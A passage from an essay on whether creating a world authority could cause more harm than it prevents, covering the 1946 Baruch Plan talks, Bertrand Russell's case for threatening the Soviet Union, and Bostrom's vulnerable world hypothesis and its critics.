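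This difficulty would be most severe for a body that inspected the whole world, since it would have to search every military base for hidden weapons. International staff might not reassure anyone. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The danger would be greatest during the transition, when some states had opened their bases and others could still attack them. Once no state could attack, the information inspectors gathered would do much less harm.

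### When states hand over power peacefully

The European Union grew peacefully, so these mechanisms do not make war inevitable. Judging by the model and the history, a peaceful transfer of power seems easier when power at the centre is divided, the transfer happens in small steps, members can take power back, and war would be ruinous for everyone.

A worldwide authority could meet the first condition for many purposes if it were split into separate agencies, as Mitrany proposed, so that no single office would be worth fighting a war over. The mutual restraint that Deudney favours would also lower the stakes that worried Waltz. Military force is harder to divide. An authority meant to stop a great power must be able to act against that power's wishes. Giving every great power a veto would remove their reason to fear the authority, but it would also prevent the authority from stopping any of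 them.

Governments could also disarm gradually. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Nobody fought a preventive war to stop these reductions, and the main nuclear powers always kept enough warheads to retaliate. The last step, to zero, is much more dangerous. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter far more when nobody else has any. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about who should disarm first when they discussed international control of atomic energy in 1946.

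A nearly disarmed world could give a large advantage to whoever attacked first. According to Fearon, no peaceful settlement can last without outside enforcement if striking first, rather than being struck, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state has a 0.7 chance of winning when it strikes first and a 0.4 chance when it is struck, the difference is 0.3, so with combined costs of 0.2 at least one side would always want to attack. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason in such simple terms. But no great powers have yet tried to live with almost no weapons.

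Agreements that members can leave, as the United States left Reagan's missile treaty in 2019, are easier to join. But the right to leave protects a state only while the state is strong enough to use it. A state that has handed over its army may not be able to rearm before the others react, and if it can rearm quickly, the others have to worry that it will do so in secret. The authority is also less likely to last if members can take their power back, so it can be expected to prevent less harm. Korab-Karpowicz reads Kant as expecting a world union only after shared culture and principles have grown over a long time. If that expectation is right, members might one day stop wanting to leave, but that would not help anyone who wants protection soon.

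The last condition is that war would be ruinous. In Powell's model, if war destroyed half of what was at stake, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would not give the declining side a reason to fight. A full-scale nuclear war could easily destroy more than half. Nuclear powers therefore have a strong reason not to fight each other over a union, even one that would weaken them.

But the prospect of ruin does not make states join. A nuclear power can refuse to give up its weapons, and the others dare not force it to, so the most likely result is neither union nor war. In Powell's model both sides know the true odds and costs, but real governments often misjudge them. A coalition might therefore start a war by threatening a nuclear state, wrongly expecting it to back down.

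## The attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

Between August 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. During those four years, the great powers negotiated over a global authority to control atomic energy. Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to impose an authority by threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb of its own.

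### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, known for running a public power agency in Tennessee. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the committee's report and finished it in March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the report's proposals would have bound states far more tightly than the United Nations Charter did.

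The consultants believed that a ban policed by inspectors would fail. The same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do with plants it was allowed to run. The consultants proposed instead that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. States could keep research laboratories and power stations, under licence and with fuel from the Authority. Any uranium mining by others would break the rules, so inspectors who found it would not need to establish its purpose. This would have eased the conflict between inspection and military secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, though inspectors would still have had to search for hidden plants.

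The Authority would spread its plants across many countries. If the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no single country would get them all. This was meant to address the commitment problem, but it would also put the means to make bombs within reach of several governments.

The weakest part of the scheme was the consultants' plan to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, which they hoped would make it useless for weapons and hard to purify again. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience has not supported it. Without denaturing, the line between safe and dangerous activities was much less clear than the consultants had hoped.

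### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to merely present the Acheson–Lilienthal report. His version left more of the mining and refining to private companies and put much more weight on punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties.

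Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) listed five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Baruch wanted to remove the permanent members' veto in the Security Council for these offences. He said that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and reckoned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

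Without the veto, the Authority would have been a federation limited to atomic energy, with rules that bound even the great powers but no army. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission. They were probably right about enforcement, but the demand to give up the veto still made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. The United States and its allies dominated the Council, and a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected the United States to run any controlling body in practice.

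Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. The table compares the three schemes.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority controls uranium supplies and runs dangerous plants, but private firms can mine and refine | States keep them |
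| Violations | Openness gives early warning | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in the last stage, with no date | The United States gives them up once control works | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

### Who would go first

Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once an adequate system of control was working. But one of the Authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its deposits while American factories were still making bombs. If Washington then abandoned the process, it would have kept its weapons and learned a lot about Soviet targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

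Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States had a stockpile of atomic bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet, he argued, it was asking the Soviet Union to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

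Gromyko's order of steps would have put the risk on the United States instead, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building some. American officials also relied on those bombs to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe, where American forces were much smaller than Soviet ones. Each government could therefore reasonably refuse the other's offer.

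Smaller, overlapping steps might have helped. The State Department's plan of December 1945 allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But the United States could rebuild any bombs it gave up, while the Soviet Union could not take back the location of a mine once American planners knew it. The United States was also keeping secret how few bombs it had. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number at 13 at the end of 1947, so even a modest first reduction would have required the Americans to reveal or surrender much of their advantage.

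### The vote and the reasons for failure

When the Commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since no system of control could work without the Soviet Union, its abstention amounted to a refusal. Talks dragged on, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

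Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any order of stages in a control plan would favour one side, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the American government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. The two governments were also quarrelling over eastern Europe, Germany and Iran. By mid-1946 American leaders were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and many of them saw little urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

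Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb soon after Hiroshima. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

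Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Saving it would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. The warning is in some tension with the conclusion, since one failure cannot show how often such talks would fail. The conclusion depends mostly on direct evidence about what the leaders wanted, and historians have much less of it for the Soviet side.

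The episode gives some support to Rousseau's claim that rulers will not agree to a common authority even when they can see the danger, but none to the claim that trying to create one does great harm. The talks failed without causing any deaths. They may have wasted some goodwill, but they did not start the arms race, since both governments' atomic programmes were already under way and continued throughout.

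### Russell's argument for a threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who began writing about the bomb three days after Hiroshima, thought the United States should not rely on negotiation. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) explained that his first choice was an international authority that alone could make atomic weapons and had enough troops to guard the uranium. He called this "Utopian" because he expected both Washington and Moscow to refuse.

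In October 1945 Russell (1945) sent the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, a paper on what America could do with the bomb. Russell's second choice was for the United States to use its temporary superiority to disarm every country that would not enter a close military alliance with it. A new League of Nations under American leadership would then keep the peace. He wrote that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He doubted that the American government would do this, because he thought Americans had too much respect for international justice, but he still wanted governments to consider it.

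Russell thought that if the United States fought soon, it would win quickly and could set up an authority that prevented later wars. If nobody acted, both sides would have bombs in the next war. He expected them to destroy every large city, laboratory and seat of government, leaving small farming communities that lived as people had in the Dark Ages. By December 1947 he had gone further, saying that another world war fought with atomic bombs would probably end all life, according to NZPA's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, a news agency report of one of his lectures.

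The Spectator (1947) reported that he approved of the Acheson–Lilienthal report and thought inspection might keep states from making bombs in peacetime, but that he expected them to expel the inspectors and start building once a war began. He therefore wanted more than Baruch's Authority, and concluded that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent this.

Some invented figures show how strong his argument is if its premises are true. Suppose a threat had an even chance of making Stalin give way, and the United States would fight a war that killed 10 million people if he refused. The threat would then lead to 5 million deaths on average. Suppose also that a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 500 million. If the threat produced a lasting authority whether Stalin yielded or lost, it would save lives on balance as long as the chance of the later war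 without it was above 1%. If the threat worked only when Stalin yielded, and fighting him left the world as dangerous as before, that chance would have to be above 2%.

The argument looks much weaker if the first war is large and Stalin is unlikely to yield. If the war would kill 100 million people and the chance of his yielding was one in ten, the threat would cause 90 million deaths on average. If an authority could be created only by his yielding, the threat would prevent at most 50 million deaths on average, even if the later war were otherwise certain. If victory also produced an authority, the threat would save lives on balance only if the chance of the later war was above 18%.

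Russell had little basis for calling the war brief. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American forces had shrunk after 1945 and could not have defeated the Soviet Union outright. Planners did not know where many important targets were. Soviet troops would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and rough estimates put the dead at millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries. In May 1948 Russell told an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that western Europe might be lost to civilisation for centuries if Soviet armies overran it, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

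Several American generals also favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and in 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving it an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack. Zaidi and Dafoe explain the decision not to strike by the public's weariness of war, the shortage of bombs and targets, the belief that diplomacy could contain Soviet expansion, and confidence that the American lead would last. This mistaken confidence may have helped to prevent a war.

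### How far Russell endorsed war

Nigel Lawson, later Britain's finance minister, heard Russell speak at Westminster School in November 1948 and recalled him saying that the United States had to launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe repeat this recollection, but it does not match the printed text of the talk. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, shows that Russell named three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": an early war, a later and far more destructive one, and submission. Russell preferred the early war, but earlier in the talk he had hoped that a stronger Western alliance would convince the Russians that they could not win, so that no war would be necessary.

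Blitz concludes that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it and did not advocate preventive war. Perkins (1994) had described Russell's position as a conditional form of preventive war, in which the West should fight unless the Soviet Union accepted international control. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins said he did not much mind which name people used so long as they understood the condition.

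The dispute is therefore partly verbal. The more important question is whether it matters how likely Russell thought the Soviet Union was to give way. Blitz thinks this likelihood does not decide whether the threat was justified. Perkins thinks Russell usually expected the Soviet Union to comply. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz takes Perkins to be offering this as a partial vindication. If we judge the threat by its results, Perkins is right that the likelihood matters, since it can reverse the answer in the examples above. But it does not always help Russell, who wrote in a 1948 article that he did not believe anyone could persuade the Russians that they would lose, "and therefore I expect a war".

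Blitz also argues that Russell's principles allowed war only against real aggression. This is hard to reconcile with an October 1945 article, which Blitz himself quotes, where Russell treated refusal to join an American-led confederation as reason enough for war. Russell said that if the Soviet Union refused after time to think it over, war would be justified and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find".

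Russell's later statements contradict one another. In 1948 he denied having urged immediate war. In November 1950, Bone records, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war. Two weeks later, in his Nobel lecture, he joked that anyone who advocated such a war should spend two hours a day in a pool of mechanical sharks. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats would make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan. In 1959 a BBC interviewer asked him whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, and he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

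Blitz regards this last answer as an old man's mistake about what he had said. But Russell added in the interview that he had hoped the Russians would yield, and that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. That seems a fair account of his position in 1945, when he preferred a settlement and was willing to risk a war to get it.

### Niebuhr and Kavka

In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), Reinhold Niebuhr criticised people who thought that the need for world order showed that a world government was possible. He accepted that tyrants sometimes impose governments by force, but he thought that force, like a contract, could do little to create a community. He compared the community to a body and the police to one of its arms, which could not put the body back together if it were in pieces.

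Many advocates of world government expected fear of the bomb to unite the world's peoples. Niebuhr replied that peoples had often united out of fear of a common enemy, but never because they feared each other. In 1949 the Americans and Russians feared each other. If Niebuhr was right, an American victory would not have created the lasting authority that Russell wanted. The United States would have had to hold down a hostile population for as long as it wanted the authority to last, and the American public might have tired of this well before the authority had prevented as much harm as the war had caused.

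Niebuhr's argument has less force against the Acheson–Lilienthal report. An agency that owns uranium mines needs much less loyalty from the public than a government that taxes people and settles their disputes. Governments might keep such a bargain out of self-interest while disliking each other, as the superpowers later did with some of their arms treaties. His objection becomes serious again once the agency has to punish a great power.

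The philosopher Gregory Kavka returned to the subject in "Nuclear Weapons and World Government" (1987), when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. A rule he had proposed in 1980 helps to show what had changed since Russell wrote. Kavka argued that when people cannot reliably quantify the risks they face but can tell which disaster is more likely, and the disasters are of roughly similar size, they should choose the option that makes disaster least likely. He used the rule to defend nuclear deterrence against unilateral disarmament, because he thought Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence.

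Kavka's rule does not fit Russell's choice in 1945, because Russell thought one disaster would be far smaller than the other. He was prepared to accept a small war that was likely in order to avoid a huge one. That option gradually disappeared after 1949. Once both sides could destroy each other's cities, a war to found a world government would have been the disaster that the government was supposed to prevent. The rule would then favour whichever policy made nuclear war less likely, and an ultimatum to a nuclear power would hardly be the safest choice.

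### No authority and no nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although nobody created the authority that Baruch or Russell wanted. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own the world's uranium and cannot disarm any state. Critics of world government can point out that deterrence and ordinary treaties seem to have been enough.

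The record counts most clearly against Russell's forecast. In 1948 he thought the best outcome would be a lasting division of the world between the two blocs. He considered this unlikely, but it is roughly what happened. Anyone who was nearly certain of a third world war should have become less certain as the decades passed without one.

The record is much weaker evidence of whether the risk was small or moderate. Seventy-seven years have passed without a nuclear war since the first Soviet test. The table shows how likely that would be at different levels of risk, if the risk were the same every year.

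| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

A 5% yearly risk of nuclear war is now hard to believe, but at a 1% risk the world would still have had almost an even chance of avoiding one until now. Someone who in 1949 thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, an authority that prevented it would save an average of 5 million lives a year at a 1% risk and 500,000 at 0.1%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 therefore does little to show which of these estimates is right, although one is ten times the other. It is even weaker evidence about the risk of a war that would have left no survivors, since nobody would be alive to record it.

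Close calls are another reason for doubt. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, but another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If either man had decided differently, other safeguards might still have prevented a war, though nobody can be sure. The risk before each decision was the same regardless of what he chose.

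## The argument that technological risk justifies the costs

People may someday invent something more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If they do, an authority able to stop it might prevent so much harm that even a terrible war to create that authority would be worth fighting. It would then look doubtful that creating the authority may do more harm than it prevents, which is the third premise of the transition objection. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case that people may face a danger this large.

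### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people can invent technologies but cannot uninvent them.

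Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear fission. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and some people would have hidden the materials. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials.

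The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
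- People and governments have the usual wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of humanity, this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. He thinks devastation on this scale, though short of extinction, is enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change.

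He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Why policing would not be enough

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation.

| Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb | A few people want mass destruction | Intensive policing in every country |
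| "Safe first strike": a nuclear attacker can escape retaliation | Governments gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the Earth | Experts overlook a hidden risk | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

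Bostrom accepts that known physics makes the last danger negligible, but he adds that experts can miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario shows most clearly why policing is not enough. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept missiles on submarines. Strategists widely believed that an attacker could not find and destroy them all, so neither side could count on escaping retaliation. That belief may have been wrong, because Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom imagines a world in which both sides could easily track submarines, each nuclear explosion destroyed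 other warheads over a wider area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. In that world, a country could have survived with little damage by striking first but would have lost everything by waiting, so fear alone could have started a war that neither government wanted.

Police who could watch every citizen would not have prevented this, since the danger came from the governments that employed them. Stronger domestic control might even increase the danger. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A global authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could send its own inspectors to check, or it could keep some weapons itself in case a state cheated.

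If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its people would put everyone at risk. Bostrom thinks a global authority would then have to make that country comply, even if it refused out of respect for privacy.

### A reason in favour, but no verdict

Bostrom concludes that preventive policing and effective global governance would together protect civilisation against most of these dangers. He calls this a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen both, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the changes would be desirable overall.

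He says he will discuss the difficulties of making these changes only a little and the possible downsides hardly at all, because readers already know them. He briefly mentions that a despotic regime could use the same surveillance to protect itself, and that an extremist ideology or special interest might permanently capture a world government. He barely discusses the harm that creating one could do. He writes that people who value their country's sovereignty may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is something like a nuclear holocaust. This is plausible, but it compares only the two outcomes, and a government deciding whether to create a world authority must also consider that the attempt might cause the holocaust.

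Suppose again that a founding war would kill 50 million people and have a one in four chance of success, and that the authority would prevent a disaster that killed 1.2 billion. The attempt would then save lives on balance only if the chance of the disaster without the authority were more than one in six. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, a chance above 2.5% would be enough. But if the founding war became nuclear and killed 500 million, the attempt would kill more people than it could be expected to save, even if the smaller disaster were otherwise certain. So even if the hypothesis implies that an authority would have a very large benefit, it doesn't follow that the benefit would exceed the harm of the transition.

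Bostrom's argument also sets few conditions on how the authority comes about. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. The authority also would not necessarily have to use only fully legitimate means. He is describing what follows from one consideration, not recommending either of these things, but they are what people who raise the transition objection fear most. Rivals might fight a preventive war to stop a superpower from becoming dominant, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think they wouldn't.

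Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, make a related criticism of the whole field that studies threats to human survival. They warn that a powerful state could present its own interests as humanity's, and they caution against overlooking the violence of enforcing security in humanity's name. They don't discuss Russell's 1945 proposal that the United States disarm every country that refused an alliance with it, but it is the sort of plan they warn about.

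"Safe first strike" is an especially hard case because the technology that would make a global authority most necessary would also make creating one most dangerous. A state that began to disarm would expose itself to attack, and inspectors who counted its missiles would learn where to target them. A superpower that wanted to impose an authority could do so most easily by launching a first strike, which the authority was supposed to prevent.

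Supporters of an authority could reply that if someone is almost certain to strike soon anyway, a dangerous attempt at union adds little to the risk. They would be right, so the transition objection is much weaker when disaster is near and almost certain than when it is remote or speculative, as most possible black balls seem to be until someone invents them.

### Acting early or waiting

The hypothesis is that devastation will become likely "at some point," so someone who believes it could still propose waiting until a particular danger appears. Bostrom thinks this would be unwise, and his main evidence is the Cold War. Both sides accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the risk by getting rid of most of their weapons. Avoiding the arms race would also have saved the world more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort, the two sides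 had agreed only to limited disarmament.

Perhaps governments would have done more if the risk had been higher. Bostrom grants this possibility but thinks it "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A more dangerous technology might also give governments stronger reasons to refuse or break an agreement.

Bostrom adds that agreements take time even when the stakes are obvious. Somebody has to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up the institutions. Reluctant countries and domestic opposition can delay this for decades, and by the time one country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. But there may be little warning of the danger, and it may come too late if people deny the danger or if governments cannot explain it without teaching others how to cause it. For a weapon that anyone could make from a published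 recipe, he thinks there could be just hours or days to respond.

His last argument for starting early is that a well-intentioned surveillance system, built carefully in calm times, might lower the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse one built in a panic. He does not apply this argument to global authorities, but it has some force there too. Before a weapon exists, nobody knows which country will have it first, so governments can negotiate on more equal terms. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that equal military strength was one of the few things that might have saved the 1946 plan for atomic energy. But governments may see no reason to negotiate about a weapon that doesn't exist.

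In a note, Bostrom also mentions the best example for the opposite view, the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They signed it without a world government in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. This was an unusually easy case, since fairly few companies made the chemicals and those companies could develop substitutes, but it shows that governments can sometimes act in time after a danger becomes visible.

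By waiting, governments would also learn what they were guarding against and which powers the authority needed. An authority built too early might be designed for the wrong threat, since inspectors at missile bases could not stop someone from making a deadly virus at home. People would also be more willing to accept an authority after a disaster. Bostrom expects that most would support universal monitoring as an urgent priority after bombs had ruined a few great cities. Countries that join willingly do not have to be conquered, which could greatly reduce the harm of the transition. But the people of those cities would already be dead, and a severe enough first disaster could leave no survivors to learn from it.

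Whether to wait or fight an early war depends on how likely late action is to fail. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology able to kill 1.2 billion people will appear, and a one in five chance that governments would then act too late. Waiting would lead to 120 million deaths on average. An early war that kills 50 million people and has a one in four chance of removing the danger would lead to 140 million. If late action is as likely to fail as to succeed, the averages rise to 300 million deaths for waiting and 275 million for the early war.

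These figures apply only if acting early means going to war, but governments can also start negotiating early. The 1946 talks did little harm when they failed. Bostrom's argument is mostly about how long it takes to reach agreements, so it supports early talks much more than early force. He says in a note that one country could impose an authority faster than many could agree on one, but only if that country were already so strong that a weak form of global governance existed.

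### Starting with partial measures

Bostrom suggests starting with "partial solutions and low-hanging fruits", and most of his examples concern biology. Governments could track dangerous materials and equipment, require suppliers to know who their customers are, and run background checks on people who work in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Countries could strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. Funding bodies could favour work that is mainly protective, such as monitoring disease outbreaks or improving air filters.

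None of these measures needs a war or a world government. Each success would weaken the case for fighting to create one, as would success with the cheap measures that Shulman and Thornley list. Bostrom warns that the measures cover only some of the dangers and may protect people only for a time. They would do nothing about a safe first strike, for example. He recommends using periods of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes for dangers of that kind, and governments could also do this without a war to create a world government.

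### Objections to the hypothesis itself

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) worries that "bad cases make bad law", a saying lawyers use to warn against changing the law because of one extreme case. He thinks it may be just as unwise to base policy on extreme but very unlikely disasters. Some of those disasters would call for more governance and others for less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. He also thinks existing institutions handle extreme possibilities especially badly, citing the response to early fears about nanotechnology. He still shares the general aim of improving governance so that people can enjoy more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

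Bostrom can answer that he weights the hypothesis by its probability. A one in a hundred chance of losing 1.2 billion lives amounts to 12 million expected deaths, and a policymaker cannot ignore that just because the scenario is extreme. But by the same reasoning, he must also count unlikely disasters that a world government might cause, and he says very little about those in his paper. Hanson is right that someone should look for new dangers on both sides.

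Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has not seen any data showing that small groups can do increasing damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the destructive power of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but found no strong trend in the damage small groups could do. This is good evidence against the claim that "easy nukes" are approaching gradually, but weak evidence against a sudden discovery. It is irrelevant to "safe first strike", where the danger comes from states, whose weapons did become far more destructive.

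Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why a dangerous discovery might come without warning. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, whose thin coating keeps them from burning. Nobody has ever seen a fire. Once chemists learn to make oxygen and a strong enough spark, anyone could start a blaze that takes oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spreads across the sands. The inhabitants would have had no reason to suspect the danger until they understood the chemistry. Nielsen says he has not done the detailed calculations.

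He contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He does not think anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about all possible future technologies. Even a cheap invention that killed everyone would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The danger of any one technology also depends on what other technologies exist. Fire, for instance, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant materials.

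A hypothesis that nobody can test may still be more or less plausible, as Nielsen says, and governments often have to act on rough judgements of risk. But reasonable people could put the probability of disaster at 2% or at 50%, and the case for a founding war depends on which estimate is used. In the example above, the disaster to be averted had to be more than one in six likely, so an estimate of 2% would rule out the war and one of 50% would justify it. Nielsen himself thinks it is not at all clear that extreme surveillance would be worth it, and he suspects that there are other ways out, though he does not say what they are.

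Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, thinks new technology may protect people from dangerous technology. Very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could make a deadly virus harmless without mass surveillance. If every technology that could destroy civilization has such an antidote to be discovered, he argues, people should pursue more technologies at once and develop them faster.

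Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and people survive only if the antidote comes out before the black ball or together with it. If they draw one ball at a time, they have a 50% chance of surviving. Drawing two at a time raises that to 56%, and five at a time to 72%. In an urn of a thousand balls, drawing two at a time makes almost no difference. Getting the antidote sooner may matter more. If a dangerous invention carries a 10% risk of disaster each year until the antidote arrives, civilisation has a 35% chance of surviving a ten-year wait and a 59% chance of surviving a five-year one.

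Faster progress would also bring the black ball sooner and give governments less time to prepare. Bostrom would prefer to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he doubts this is enough, because some protections may be much harder to invent than the weapons they guard against. Nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. A missile shield might even make a first strike safer for the attacker, who could use it to stop the victim's remaining missiles.

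Tabarrok's other main criticism is that a government with the power to prevent disaster may not use it. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the problem of a safe first strike becomes "trivial", because the authority would forbid it. Tabarrok replies that governments already have the power to solve many problems within their borders but often make them worse, for example by subsidising fossil fuels. A world government with similar incentives might do the same. This is a good reason to expect less benefit from a global authority than Bostrom's examples suggest, though rulers have a much stronger personal interest in avoiding nuclear war than in cutting subsidies.

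One reader objected that Tabarrok treats Bostrom as advocating positions he only analyses. The objection seems mostly fair. Bostrom does claim that general protection against black balls would require much stronger policing and global governance. But he accepts that narrower measures could deal with particular dangers, and he leaves open whether the general remedy would be desirable overall.

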